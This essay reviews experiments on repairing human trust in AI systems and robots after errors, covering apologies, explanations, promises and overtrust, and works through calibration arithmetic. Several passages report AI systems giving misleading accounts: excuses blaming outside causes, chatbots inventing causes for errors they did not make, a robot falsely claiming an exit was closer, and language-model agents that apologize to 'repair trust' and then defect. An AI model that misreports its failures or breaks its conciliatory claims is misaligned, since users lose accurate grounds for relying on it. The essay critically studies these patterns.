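Pareek and colleagues' AI failed badly. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) instead studied what happens after a single mistake by an otherwise good system. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research institute, 68 people looked at a language model's answers to 20 general trivia questions, and the third answer was wrong. After each answer, they rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model.

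Each participant either saw confidence scores, read an explanation of what the system could do, or could give feedback and had some control over the system. Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. The curve was the same for all three remedies. Ratings of the answers' reliability recovered much faster than trust did.

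We would expect some lag in trust even from people who judge well, though Martell and colleagues take the slow recovery as a sign that early errors can do lasting damage. A reliability rating concerns one answer, and the fourth was right despite the error in the third, whereas trust concerns the model, which had now made a mistake. Someone who simply tracked the share of correct answers would have put the model at 100 per cent after two questions, 67 after three, 80 after five, 90 after ten and 95 after twenty. That score drops sharply, then recovers more and more slowly and never returns to 100.

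Other methods besides a tally are also sensible. The classifier's user from the earlier examples, who thinks that a system is either good (right 90 times in 100) or poor (right 60 times in 100), would recover trust faster than a tally would suggest. If she starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the model is good, two right answers raise the odds to 9 to 1, and the error lowers them to 2.25 to 1. Four more right answers raise them to about 11 to 1, so by the seventh question she is more confident than she was before the mistake. By the twentieth she would be almost certain that the model is good.

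At the end of the study, some participants still expressed distrust. If they were thinking about trivia questions of the same kind, that distrust is hard to justify by either method after 17 right answers in a row. But they may have been thinking about language models in general, and their distrust might then be well founded for reasons unrelated to these 20 questions. Martell and colleagues suggest that early errors may harm trust "irrevocably", but the experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, because trust was still rising when it stopped.

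The timing of the error deserves more attention than the remedies. Pareek and colleagues placed the AI's first mistake on the seventh picture because earlier research had found that early mistakes reduce trust more than late ones. If a system's accuracy doesn't change, the order of its right and wrong answers is irrelevant to how accurate it is. One error in ten answers is the same record whether the error comes first or last. If accuracy can change, recent answers should count for more, which makes an early error less important. Either way, a user who trusts a system less at the end because its error came early has made a mistake. Trying to raise that user's trust could be warranted, and an experimenter could identify such cases by giving two groups the same answers in a different order.

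The study can't show whether any of the three remedies would do that. Every participant received a remedy, so equal recovery might mean that all three worked or that none did. With about 23 people per remedy, the study might also have missed moderate differences between them. Unlike the messages about regret and updates, each remedy could in principle help people judge single answers. A confidence score would have been useful if it was low on the third question and high on the rest. If it was high on all 20, it would have made the error look worse.

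### Blame and the weight of advice

Turel and Cui measured reliance directly, by how far people moved their own estimates towards an adviser's. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary of their 2026 paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes two experiments in which people took advice from an AI or a human expert. Some people estimated weights, which have a right answer, and others scored attractiveness, which doesn't. The adviser gave accurate estimates and then a badly wrong one. It then did nothing, only apologized, apologized and blamed its own limits, or apologized and blamed something outside itself. Turel and Cui compared people's reliance on the advice before and after.

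According to that summary, a simple apology from the AI did not reliably restore either reliance or confidence. After an error and an apology, the weight people gave to advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and by 0.34 for the human. The weight normally runs from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), so both falls are large. For example, someone who first guesses 60 kg, is advised 80 kg and gives the advice a weight of 0.7 would settle on 74 kg. After the error and apology, she would settle on 65 kg if the advice came from the AI and about 67 kg if it came from the human. People's stated confidence in the advice did not show the same difference between AI and human.

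The result fits algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon a computer's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, which Dietvorst and colleagues described in 2015. But in two experiments reported in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), where people chose between an AI and a human forecaster, the aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger. Turel and Cui's adviser made a conspicuous error, so the gap between 0.45 and 0.34 may not carry over to the small mistakes that users see more often.

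Neither fall is obviously too big. If two people's errors are independent and neither leans high or low, the best weight for the other person's estimate depends on how large each one's typical error is:

best weight = (own typical error)² ÷ [(own typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

Suppose a user's estimates are typically off by 10 kg, and an adviser's first four are typically off by 5 kg. The best weight on the advice is 100/125, or 0.8. The adviser then misses by 20 kg, which doubles its root-mean-square error over all five estimates to 10 kg and lowers the best weight to 0.5. In this example a drop of 0.3 is right and a drop of 0.45 is an overreaction, though 0.45 could be right after a worse miss or a shorter record. If the human and the AI had the same record, people should have reduced their reliance on both equally, unless they had some reason to think the AI's mistake was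 more likely to recur. They might well have had one, since a program that misreads one picture will tend to misread others like it, while a person may just have had a lapse of attention.

When people estimated weights, the AI regained more reliance by blaming something external than by blaming itself, and it gained more from external blame than a human expert did. The explanations made no detectable difference when people scored attractiveness. OwnYourAI reports a test statistic of 55.27 for the advantage of external blame, which is strong evidence that the advantage exists but doesn't measure its size. The advantage agrees with the result for machine-like agents in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, but not with Chen and colleagues' result for an AI doctor in a plain chat window.

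The two explanations in Turel and Cui's experiment have nearly the same content. In the self-blame example, the tool does not yet support certain features in the image. In the external-blame example, the information fed into the AI did not include similar images. A user who believes either one should expect the AI to fail on more images of that kind and to do as well as before on the rest. The self-blame version also hints at future improvement, so if anything it gives slightly more reason to return. Yet people relied more on the AI that blamed its data. According to the summary, people assume an AI's competence is fixed, so an admission of weakness sounds permanent. That assumption is wrong about most software, and the extra reliance it produces is unrelated to how accurate the next estimate will be.

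Either explanation could help people in a way that the average weight of advice would miss. In the example with the scales, a user who knew which images confused the AI could ignore its advice on those and go back to a weight of 0.8 on all the others. She would do better than someone who gave every estimate a weight of 0.5. To find out whether people do this, an experimenter would have to look separately at the images the explanation covers and those it doesn't. Turel and Cui varied the adviser, the apology and the task, but not how accurate the adviser was after apologizing.

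The summary also raises the possibility that an apology may blame an outside cause for an internal fault when kindness and keeping the relationship matter more than strict honesty. Its example is a navigation aid that has to keep its users calm in a dangerous situation, but this example works against the idea. A driver who is told that bad map data caused a wrong turn will keep trusting the device wherever she thinks the map is good. If the real cause is a faulty position sensor, the device could fail in those places too, while she remains calm and relies on it.

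## Experiments on explaining a failure

A driver who knows that her navigation device loses its position in tunnels can ignore it there and follow it everywhere else. An apology would not have told her about the tunnels. The argument for explaining a failure is that a good explanation raises trust where the system works and lowers it where it doesn't, so it can improve a user's decisions even if her average trust stays the same.

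### What a good explanation is worth

Suppose the classifier is right on 95 per cent of daytime photographs and 50 per cent of night-time ones, and 80 of every 100 photographs were taken during the day. The user, working alone, is right 75 per cent of the time, day or night. If she accepts every label, she makes 86 right decisions in 100, made up of 76 on the day photographs and 10 on the night ones. If she ignores the classifier, she makes 75. If she accepts its labels by day and decides for herself at night, she makes 91.

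One wrong label on a night photograph won't teach her to do this, because she could equally blame the animal, the camera or bad luck. An explanation can, but only under certain conditions.

The explanation has to be true to help her. If the company wrongly blames bright sunlight for the classifier's errors, and she therefore accepts its labels only at night, she makes 70 right decisions, fewer than she would make without the classifier.

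The explanation also has to be specific about where the failures occur. If it mentions only "poor light", she may decide for herself on photographs taken on cloudy days too. If those make up a quarter of the day photographs, she makes 87 right decisions, hardly more than if she had accepted everything. And she has to remember the explanation. If she forgets it on half of the night photographs, she makes between 88 and 89 right decisions.

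Finally, she has to be able to check the explanation, or she can't tell whether it is true or just convenient. She could test the classifier on five night photographs of animals she can identify. If it is right half the time at night, it has a 3 per cent chance of labelling all five correctly, compared with 77 per cent if it does as well at night as by day. Five right answers would be a strong reason to doubt the explanation.

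Even then, the explanation improves her decisions only if she has something more accurate than the classifier to rely on at night. If she is also right only half the time at night, she makes 86 right decisions whether or not she follows the classifier then.

### How people learn where a system fails

People can discover such patterns without an explanation if they see how their decisions turn out. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, players could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that gave the right one. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. Players could not judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

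In the simplest versions, Marvin failed on every object of one kind, such as small circles, and on nothing else. Players learned this slowly. One player learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour was irrelevant. If someone had told her that Marvin got small circles wrong, she could have avoided most of those losses. Players did worse when the pattern took longer to describe, such as failing on both red squares and small circles, and generally when the objects had more visible features.

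Irregular failures were much harder to learn. In one version, Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of one kind of object and 15 per cent of all others, and the share of players who made the best choice stayed close to half throughout. The classifier is irregular in the same way, since it gets some day photographs wrong and half the night ones right, so its user might never find the pattern by herself. But the game may exaggerate the difficulty. Accepting Marvin's verdict on the ordinary objects earned only 1 cent on average in that version, so players who always pressed the button lost very little by not learning the pattern.

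Irregular failures also make a true explanation harder to believe. About one time in eight, the classifier will label three night photographs in a row correctly, and a user who sees this may conclude that the explanation was wrong. Other failures are regular, but the user can't see the pattern. If the classifier fails on pictures from one model of camera and nothing in them identifies the camera, she can't act on the explanation. Bansal and colleagues suggest that software could tell users where a system fails, but they did not give any players such a description.

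An explanation can also go out of date. Suppose an update makes the classifier right 95 per cent of the time at night but only 90 per cent by day. It is now right on 91 photographs in 100 instead of 86, but a user who still relies on it only by day makes 87 right decisions, down from 91. Bansal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which updating an AI to a more accurate version hurt the performance of the people working with it, because the new version made errors where they had learned to trust the old one. Telling the user only that the classifier has improved would not solve this problem. The user needs to know that it is now reliable at night and slightly less reliable by day.

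### Explaining single answers

Explaining one answer is different from explaining where a system fails. For the octopus error, an explanation of the answer might be that the program mistook long, curved limbs for snakes. The user would then know how the program got that label, but not which other animals it will get wrong.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to test whether explaining an AI's individual answers improves people's decisions. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the answer.

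When judging beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. No kind of explanation, including those written by one of the researchers, did significantly better than confidence alone on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, the explanations mostly shifted people's response bias (how readily they accepted the AI's answer) rather than their sensitivity (how well they told right answers from wrong ones).

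The law school questions show how this can happen. One of the researchers wrote a plausible supporting argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, so the arguments couldn't help people spot errors.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation were about 5 per cent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such clear mistakes.

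The confidence score seems to have helped people decide when to rely on the AI, as a good explanation of a failure should. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident, and on 18 of the other 25. If people had accepted its answers on the first group and judged the second group themselves with their usual 82 per cent accuracy, they would have been right 89 per cent of the time, which is the accuracy they reached. The match may be a coincidence, because the reviews where the AI was less confident were probably harder for people too.

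People liked the explanations even though they gained little from them. In one version, the explanation also gave reasons for the other answer when the AI's confidence was low. With hand-written versions of these explanations, 70 per cent of participants found the AI's help useful on beer reviews, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. A company that chose explanations by asking users whether they were helpful would have picked this version, despite having no good evidence that it improved decisions.

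### Explanations after a failure

In these experiments, the explanations came with every answer, but other researchers have tested explanations given after something has gone wrong. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the player called the robot to a fire that needed both of them, and it didn't come for 30 seconds. Half the players read "I'm busy," and the other half read that the robot first had to help someone get out of the building. That explanation was true, but the players couldn't see the person it was helping.

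On a scale from 1 to 10, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 after the short message and from 7.95 to 4.74 after the explanation, so the explanation made little difference at first. The robot then behaved identically in both groups. By the end, players who read the explanation had regained almost all the trust they had lost, reaching 7.89, while the others had regained about half, reaching 6.21.

Perhaps the explanation affected how players understood what happened next. If the robot had stayed away to save someone, players would expect it to help again afterwards, and it did. Those who read only "I'm busy" had less reason to think the refusal was a one-off.

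The longer questionnaire, which players filled out before and after the game, gives a much weaker result. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. Only the fall without the explanation was statistically significant, which the researchers take as a sign that the explanation helped. But the two falls differ by only about half a point, which is far too little to support any conclusion with 19 people in each group.

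Because the robot really had a good reason, players who trusted it again were probably right to. The experiment did not include a robot that gave the same reason falsely. A player who couldn't see the evacuation could not have told the two robots apart. The game also required players to use the robot on some fires, so it did not measure whether they would have chosen to rely on it.

*Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025) compared explanations with apologies. In the experiment, 357 people used a customer service chatbot for a simulated online shop, and it misunderstood a request or failed to understand it at all. The chatbot then apologized, asked the customer questions, explained its interpretation, offered other options, or did nothing. The apology, the explanation and the options all raised trust compared with doing nothing, while asking questions did not. Overall, the human-like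 repairs (the apology and the questions) did not differ significantly from the more technical ones.

TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* summarizes a later experiment by the same researchers, with 261 people. The two kinds of repair again restored similar levels of trust, but people who received the technical explanations were more likely to keep using the chatbot. An accompanying illustration shows an explanation as a list of words with scores, such as +0.78 for "jeans", +0.65 for "missing" and −0.13 for "cap". Customers who see which words the chatbot relied on can rephrase their requests, so it may be reasonable for them to keep using it. They may also keep using it because the numbers look impressive. To tell which, researchers would have to compare how well the chatbot handled later requests from people shown a true list and people shown an invented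 one.

Explanations can also restore trust in physical tasks. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from a chatbot. They trusted it more when it communicated its mistakes than when it attempted no repair, and earlier messages tended to work better. The paper treats this as important for calibrating trust, but the comparison with no repair does not show that people had trusted the chatbot too little.

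This gap is common in research on explanations. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers* announces a review of 107 user experiments. The reviewers did the review because it was unclear how explanations affect people's opinions of a system and how those opinions affect real outcomes.

### What people want from an explanation

People may prefer explanations for reasons unrelated to calibration. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people saw conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a woman called Alice pointed it out. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking, invented a citation, or suggested nursing or teaching to Alice without considering engineering. Participants then chose between two of three types of reply. The plain reply only said sorry, the empathic one described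 how the mistake might have affected Alice, and the explanatory one gave a cause. All three ended with the same correction.

Overall, people liked the explanatory replies best and the plain ones least. They clearly preferred the explanation for the booking error, where the chatbot admitted that it had ignored a difference in time zones. This explanation is also useful, because Alice now knows to check the time zone on her next booking. People preferred empathy for the biased career advice, and none of the replies to the invented citation was significantly more popular than the others.

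The citation case matters most for calibration. The chatbot explained that it generates text from patterns in its training data without verifying it in real time, then offered another citation. If Alice had taken the explanation seriously, she would have checked the second citation as carefully as the first, but in the script she answers, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" The second paper existed, so her trust did no harm this time.

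Ashktorab and colleagues also asked people why they had rejected a reply. About 7 per cent of those who rejected an explanatory reply said the explanation had made the chatbot less credible. The researchers list this as a weakness, but an honest explanation from a chatbot that invents citations should make it less credible, at least on citations. The study measured which reply people preferred, so it can't show whether any of the replies would have led them to check more.

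### Blaming an outside cause

Because an honest explanation can lower trust, the explanation that restores the most trust may not be the most informative one. In Bai and Chen's experiment, a robot restored the most trust by blaming an outside cause. Kim and Song found the same for machine-like agents, and Turel and Cui for an AI that estimated weights. Blaming an outside cause works often enough to tempt designers, but it doesn't always work best. Ashktorab and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot preserved more trust by admitting to a fault in its speech module than by shifting the blame.

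Suppose the classifier mislabels a fox at night, and the company can either admit that it fails on night photographs or make the excuse that the file was damaged during the upload. If the user believes the excuse, she goes back to accepting every label and makes 86 right decisions in 100. If she believes the honest explanation, she accepts labels only for the 80 daytime photographs and makes 91 right decisions. The difference comes from the 20 night photographs, where she is right on 10 after the excuse and 15 after the honest explanation. A company that counts accepted labels would choose the excuse. Users might also report more overall trust after the excuse, so a researcher would have to ask about day and night separately to see the benefit of the honest explanation.

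An explanation that cites an outside cause can be more than an excuse. Darkness is outside the classifier, but a user learns as much from "it was too dark" as from "I can't see well in the dark". An explanation like this helps her if the cause will occur again and she can recognize it when it does. If the company blames a damaged file, she learns almost nothing about the next photograph, even if the company is telling the truth.

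People can also mistake a true outside cause for an excuse. In the explanatory reply in the career conversation, the chatbot called its assumption biased and attributed it to stereotypes in its training data. Some participants thought it was avoiding responsibility. Across all the conversations, 12 per cent of those who rejected an explanatory reply said that it made excuses or shifted the blame. A designer who left out the training data for this reason would please more users but tell them less about which other advice might be biased.

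### Models' accounts of their own errors

Explaining a failure truthfully requires knowing what caused it. Engineers can sometimes find the cause by testing the system. A chatbot's users are more likely to ask the chatbot, which will usually give a reason. But a language model produces this reason the same way it produces its other answers, by generating text that fits the conversation. It may have no access to how it made the mistake, so a plausible reason can still be false.

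The experiments on people don't test how often such explanations are accurate. The researchers wrote the explanations for Alice's chatbot themselves, and the firefighting robot's message was a fixed line. Harland and colleagues reviewed work from 2020 to 2023 and found little technical research on giving systems the abilities an apology requires, such as working out the cause of a failure.

Ashktorab and colleagues do give one reason for doubt, writing that current chatbots tend to take responsibility for anything the user is unhappy with. A chatbot that admits to an error whenever someone complains will sometimes explain errors it never made. A researcher could measure this by objecting to 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones and counting how often the chatbot gives a cause for each group. If it does so equally often for both, its explanation is no evidence that there was an error, let alone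 of what caused it.

To test a stated cause, the researcher has to change it and see whether the error goes away. If a chatbot says it got a booking wrong because it ignored the time zone, she could repeat the request twenty times with the time zone spelled out and twenty times without. If it makes the mistake equally often both ways, its explanation was probably wrong. LIME, the method that highlighted words in the reviews, similarly removes words from the text and records how the AI's answer changes, so it doesn't depend on the AI's own description of its reasons. An explanation like "My training data was biased" is much harder to test, because users can't retrain the model.

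How accurate these accounts must be depends on how much harm a false one does. Suppose the classifier's user always acts on its account of its errors. She makes 91 right decisions in 100 when the account correctly attributes the errors to night-time. When it wrongly attributes them to daytime, she relies on the classifier only at night and makes 70. She would make 86 by accepting every label, so the accounts must be right more than 76 per cent of the time for her to do better on average.

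If the false accounts instead attribute failures to something harmless, such as animals facing left, she loses much less. If a tenth of the animals face left and she decides for herself on those, she makes about 85 right decisions, and the accounts need to be right only about 18 per cent of the time for her to benefit overall. Before letting the system explain its own failures, the company could repeat requests in this way to estimate how often its accounts are right and how much harm the false ones do.

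## Experiments on promising to do better

Unlike an explanation of a past failure, a promise is about the system's future answers, so users can find out whether it was kept. Later answers can't prove that an apology was insincere. A company that expects users to notice a broken promise has some reason not to make one it can't keep, so a promise could be better evidence than an apology. But users can notice a broken promise only if it was specific enough to check.

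"I'll do better" is too vague a promise for a user to check easily. The classifier that is right on 95 per cent of daytime photographs and half of night-time ones gets 86 in 100 right overall. If the company fixes the night-time problem completely, the figure rises to 95. A user told only that the program will "do better" would have to check well over a hundred photographs to be confident that it has. If she is told that it will do better on night photographs, she needs to check only about ten of those. A repaired classifier would get at least eight of the ten right 99 per cent of the time, and an unrepaired one 5 per cent of the time.

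### A promise during a fire alarm

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested promises in the evacuation experiment that Pak and Rovira reinterpreted. Online participants followed a guide robot through a simulated office to a meeting room. The robot led one group there directly and took the others on a detour through another room. Then a fire alarm sounded, and everyone had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to a marked exit about equally far away.

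Among people the robot had guided by a direct route, 71 per cent followed it in the emergency. Among those it had taken on a detour and shown no message, 24 per cent did. Other people who had taken the detour saw an apology or a promise in a speech bubble, either in the meeting room ("I promise to be a better guide next time") or during the alarm ("I promise to be a better guide this time"). Messages in the meeting room did not detectably increase the share who followed. Messages during the alarm raised it to about the level seen after the direct route.

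The evidence that timing matters is firmer for promises than for apologies, because only the late promise did clearly better than its early version. Robinette and colleagues suspect that people discount promises about "next time" because a next time may never come.

The study may have exaggerated the effect of the late messages by excluding the 29 per cent of participants who couldn't pick the robot's message from a list afterwards. People in the meeting room had time to read the speech bubble whatever they did next. During the alarm, people who ran straight for the marked exit may never have read it and would then have been excluded, while those who followed the robot were looking at it.

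Participants came to no harm by trusting the robot again, since both exits were about equally close. But their trust didn't depend on whether the message was true. Another late message, "This exit is closer", also brought people back to the robot, although the exit was no closer, and Robinette and colleagues note that nobody tried to confirm it. They advise that a robot should wait to address its mistake until the person next has to decide whether to trust it. That may be the best time to get people to follow, but it is also when they have the least chance to check. A promise in the meeting room would at least give them time to watch how the robot behaved on the way to the next room.

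### Promises that robots repeat and break

In Esterwood and Robert's ten-box warehouse task, the robot made three errors and promised after each one, "I'll do better next time and get the right box." Taken literally, it kept this promise every time, because the next box was correct. But after each of the first two promises, it picked two of the next three boxes correctly, the same rate as before it had promised anything.

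With 20 people per group, no message had a detectable overall effect on the loss of trust after any of the three errors. The promise worked better on people who already liked the idea of working with robots, and it may have been the least effective message for the others. Esterwood and Robert explain this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people try to reduce conflicts between their beliefs and their experience. If they are right, the promise worked by letting people who expected good work from a robot keep that expectation despite the evidence against it. The result is fragile, since the difference between a promise and silence only just reached statistical significance, and only after one of the three errors.

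*Robots who goof*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes an earlier experiment in which 164 people did a similar task with a robot that used the same four kinds of message. Promises restored people's belief that the robot meant well, but not their belief in its ability or integrity. That response is sensible, because a promise is about intentions. Esterwood and Robert also cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which a promise repaired trust only when an explanation came with it. An explanation can give people some reason to think the next attempt will differ from the last.

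A robot that breaks a promise may lose more trust than if it had only apologized. In the online study *Robot Broken Promise* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023), a robot whose words didn't match its non-verbal signals failed, apologized, and then failed again. In some versions it added a warning or a promise to the apology. Trust fell significantly more after a broken promise than after a general apology. *WSM-Aware HRI* later cited the study to report that trust drops more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler kinds of repair, but the comparison was with only one simpler repair.

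A follow-up, *Broken Trust* (2024), replaced the robot with a human actor. Trust fell after the actor's first failure but not after the second, whichever repair the actor used, whereas the choice of repair had made a difference for the robot. Perhaps people excuse a person's repeated failure as a lapse but take a robot's as a sign that nobody has changed the software.

The sharper fall in trust is justified if it concerns the robot's promises, but not if it concerns its skill. The second failure is the same evidence about the robot's skill whether it had promised or apologized. People who heard the promise have also learned that the robot's claims about its own future are unreliable, so they should give its next promise less weight. They have no reason to expect more errors from it than people who heard the apology do. A single trust score would not separate trust in the robot's promises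 from trust in its skill.

### Promises between people

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow studied promises between people in *Promises and Lies*. In each of seven rounds, the 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, each chose whether to keep $6 or pass it to a partner. If they passed it, it tripled to $18, and the partner chose how much to return. The experimenters scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants saw the partner's choice even in rounds when they had kept their money.

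Before the third round, some participants received a handwritten note in which the partner promised to return $9 from then on, even in the final round. Others received an apology, both messages or neither. The promise alone raised the share who passed their money by an estimated 58 percentage points in round 3, 35 in round 4 and 15 in round 5. The estimated difference was a statistically uncertain 7 points in round 6 and zero in the long run. The people who received the promise were already about 13 points more likely to pass in round 2, before they read it, so its real effect was probably somewhat smaller. The apology alone made no detectable difference in round 3.

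The promise was true, and it saved people two or three rounds of waiting. Anyone who kept the $6 in round 3 missed a $9 return. People who received no message learned the same thing later from the partner's behaviour, because the experiment showed them what the partner would have done. Someone who stops using a classifier does not see what it would have done.

Pareek and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their AI's promise had no measurable effect, and its apology probably had a small one. The type of failure may explain the difference. The partner in the money game chose to keep $18 and could choose to return $9 the next time, whereas a classifier can't choose to identify a ptarmigan correctly. People who believe a promise to be fair but ignore a promise to be more accurate may be judging both quite well.

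Half of the participants had also received lies. Before round 1 the partner wrote, "If you pass to me I'll return $12 to you," and returned nothing. Before round 2 the partner wrote, "I'll really return $12 this time," and again returned nothing. Even so, the share of these participants who passed their money in round 2 was 35 percentage points higher than among those who had received no message. The promise before round 3 was true, but it added only about 7 points, compared with 58 among participants who had not been lied to. The lies lowered long-run trust by an estimated 37 points among people who received no later message. A robot that promises to get the right box after each of three errors is much like this partner, but its users see no later run of perfect rounds to correct their impression.

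The wording of the promise may matter too. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let players in another trust game send only a standard promise instead of writing their own messages, and found that these promises did much less to increase cooperation. The promises in the robot experiments were also stock phrases.

### What would make a chatbot's promise true

Suppose a chatbot invents a citation, the user complains, and it replies, "I'm sorry, I won't do that again." Whether or not a machine can make a promise, this reply is a prediction. The prediction fails for a chatbot with fixed weights and no lasting memory.

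1. The chatbot computes each reply from its weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and from the text it receives, which consists of the company's standing instructions and the conversation so far. The software then picks among the likely continuations partly at random.
2. For the rest of the conversation, that text includes the complaint and the promise. They may make another invented citation less likely, but they don't rule one out. In a very long conversation, the software may also cut or condense the early messages.
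3. The conversation leaves the weights as they were. Changing them takes further training, which the company has to run separately.
4. When the user starts a new conversation, the text contains neither the complaint nor the promise.
5. The same weights and the same text give the same odds. If the chatbot invented citations in 20 of every 100 such requests before the promise, it will do so in 20 of every 100 afterwards, for this user and for everyone else.

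At that rate, the chance of getting through ten new conversations without another invented citation is 11 per cent.

Memory features change the fourth step. The software saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the text of later ones. This helps only if the software saves the note and retrieves it when it is relevant, and the model follows it. The reply "I'll remember that" does none of these things by itself. If each happens nine times in ten, the note takes effect 73 times in 100. If it then always prevents the error, the rate of invented citations falls from 20 in 100 to about 5.

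Whether a note can prevent an error depends on the error's cause. A note of Alice's time zone would supply the fact the chatbot lacked when it got her booking wrong. A note not to invent citations contains no information about which papers exist, though it may lead the model to cite fewer papers. Notes also usually help only the user whose conversation produced them.

A company can apply a new rule to every user by adding it to the model's standing instructions, but the model may fail to follow it. A separate program that looks up each citation in a library catalogue and deletes those it can't find works regardless of what the model writes. It would still let through a real paper that doesn't support the claim. A librarian who read each reply could catch that too, but only where someone is willing to pay for the librarian's time.

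Retraining changes the model's weights for every user. It can also introduce errors where users had learned to rely on the old version, as in the earlier experiment that Bansal and colleagues cite. The company therefore has to test the new version on fresh requests before it knows whether it has kept its promise.

Someone at the company has to make most of these changes. But an agent with permission to edit its own instruction file can add a rule itself, and the user can open the file to check. An ordinary chatbot can't arrange its own retraining during a conversation, so its promise is true only if someone has already made the change or is going to make it, and the chatbot may have no information about either.

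### Whether agents act on their conciliatory messages

Ufeoshi and colleagues tested whether language-model agents cooperate after apologizing. Two copies of the same model played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told the agents how the previous round had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologize, wrote a message of up to 30 words, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse, repairing trust and future strategic benefit. After seeing each other's messages, both chose whether to cooperate.

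The four models behaved very differently over 8,640 games. Claude Opus 4.8 apologized even after both agents had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologized after the other agent had exploited it, then kept defecting even when that agent cooperated. In another version, an apologizing agent could also take on some of the other's penalty. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did this after defecting, mutual cooperation followed, but it did not for Claude and Mistral.

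An agent that gives "repairing trust" as its reason and then defects has broken something close to a promise, though Ufeoshi and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between language and behaviour and don't infer an intention to deceive. The payoffs gave the agents some reason to defect. In the standard version, an agent facing a cooperator received a penalty of 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and the game ended there. The compensation was also less of a sacrifice than it looks, because the adjusted penalties only informed the next choice and didn't count towards any later payoff. The contrast between the models therefore shows how they respond to a described sacrifice, and they might respond differently to a real one. The agents also had no history together, since the researchers wrote the previous round for them.

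Ufeoshi and colleagues point out that much earlier work on apologies from AI examined how people receive them, not what the system does next. A similar experiment could test a chatbot's promise. A researcher would give the chatbot requests on which it often invents citations, complain about the errors, and let it promise to stop in only half of the conversations. She would then repeat similar requests in the same conversation, in a new one, and in a new one with memory switched on. The group without a promise is needed because the complaint alone might improve the next answer. If both groups had the same error rate, the promise would not have predicted fewer errors.

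### Promises that users can check

A promise improves calibration when it tells users what they can rely on and starting when. Suppose the company announces that a new version, due on 1 March, will label at least 90% of night photographs correctly. Until then, the user should keep judging night photographs herself. After that, she can test the claim on ten photographs of animals she knows.

The promised result matters more than the promised act. A company that says "We will update the model" keeps its promise on the day of the update even if the new version is no better, just as the warehouse robot got the next box right without improving. A company that promises a specific accuracy on night photographs keeps its promise only if the labels improve, provided the photographs in its test resemble the user's.

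If the company writes "We're working hard to improve" instead, it sets no deadline that it could miss. A user reassured by this promise may go back to accepting every label straight away. She would then make 86 right decisions in 100, instead of the 91 she would make by judging the night photographs herself. If she handles 200 photographs a day and the repair takes 20 working days, she makes 200 fewer right decisions by going back early. The company keeps her as a customer during that time, whether or not anyone is working on a repair.

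Giving a date and a figure also makes the promise more damaging to a company that has no repair coming. If every user tested ten night photographs on 1 March, and left unless at least eight labels were right, a company that hadn't repaired its classifier would lose about 95 per cent of them. If only one user in ten ran the test, it would lose fewer than one in ten, and might well accept that loss for another month of business. An outside auditor who tests the new version on their own photographs and publishes the result would make breaking the promise damaging even when most users never check.

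## Experiments on lowering trust that is too high

Apologies and promises are meant for people who have lost trust in a machine. Some people keep trusting a machine after watching it fail, and a message that raises their trust further leaves them worse off. Researchers working on evacuation robots found this problem while looking for cases of too little trust.

### People who followed a faulty robot

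Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building that seemed to be on fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the set-up. Volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which sometimes led people into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. Once the volunteers were behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

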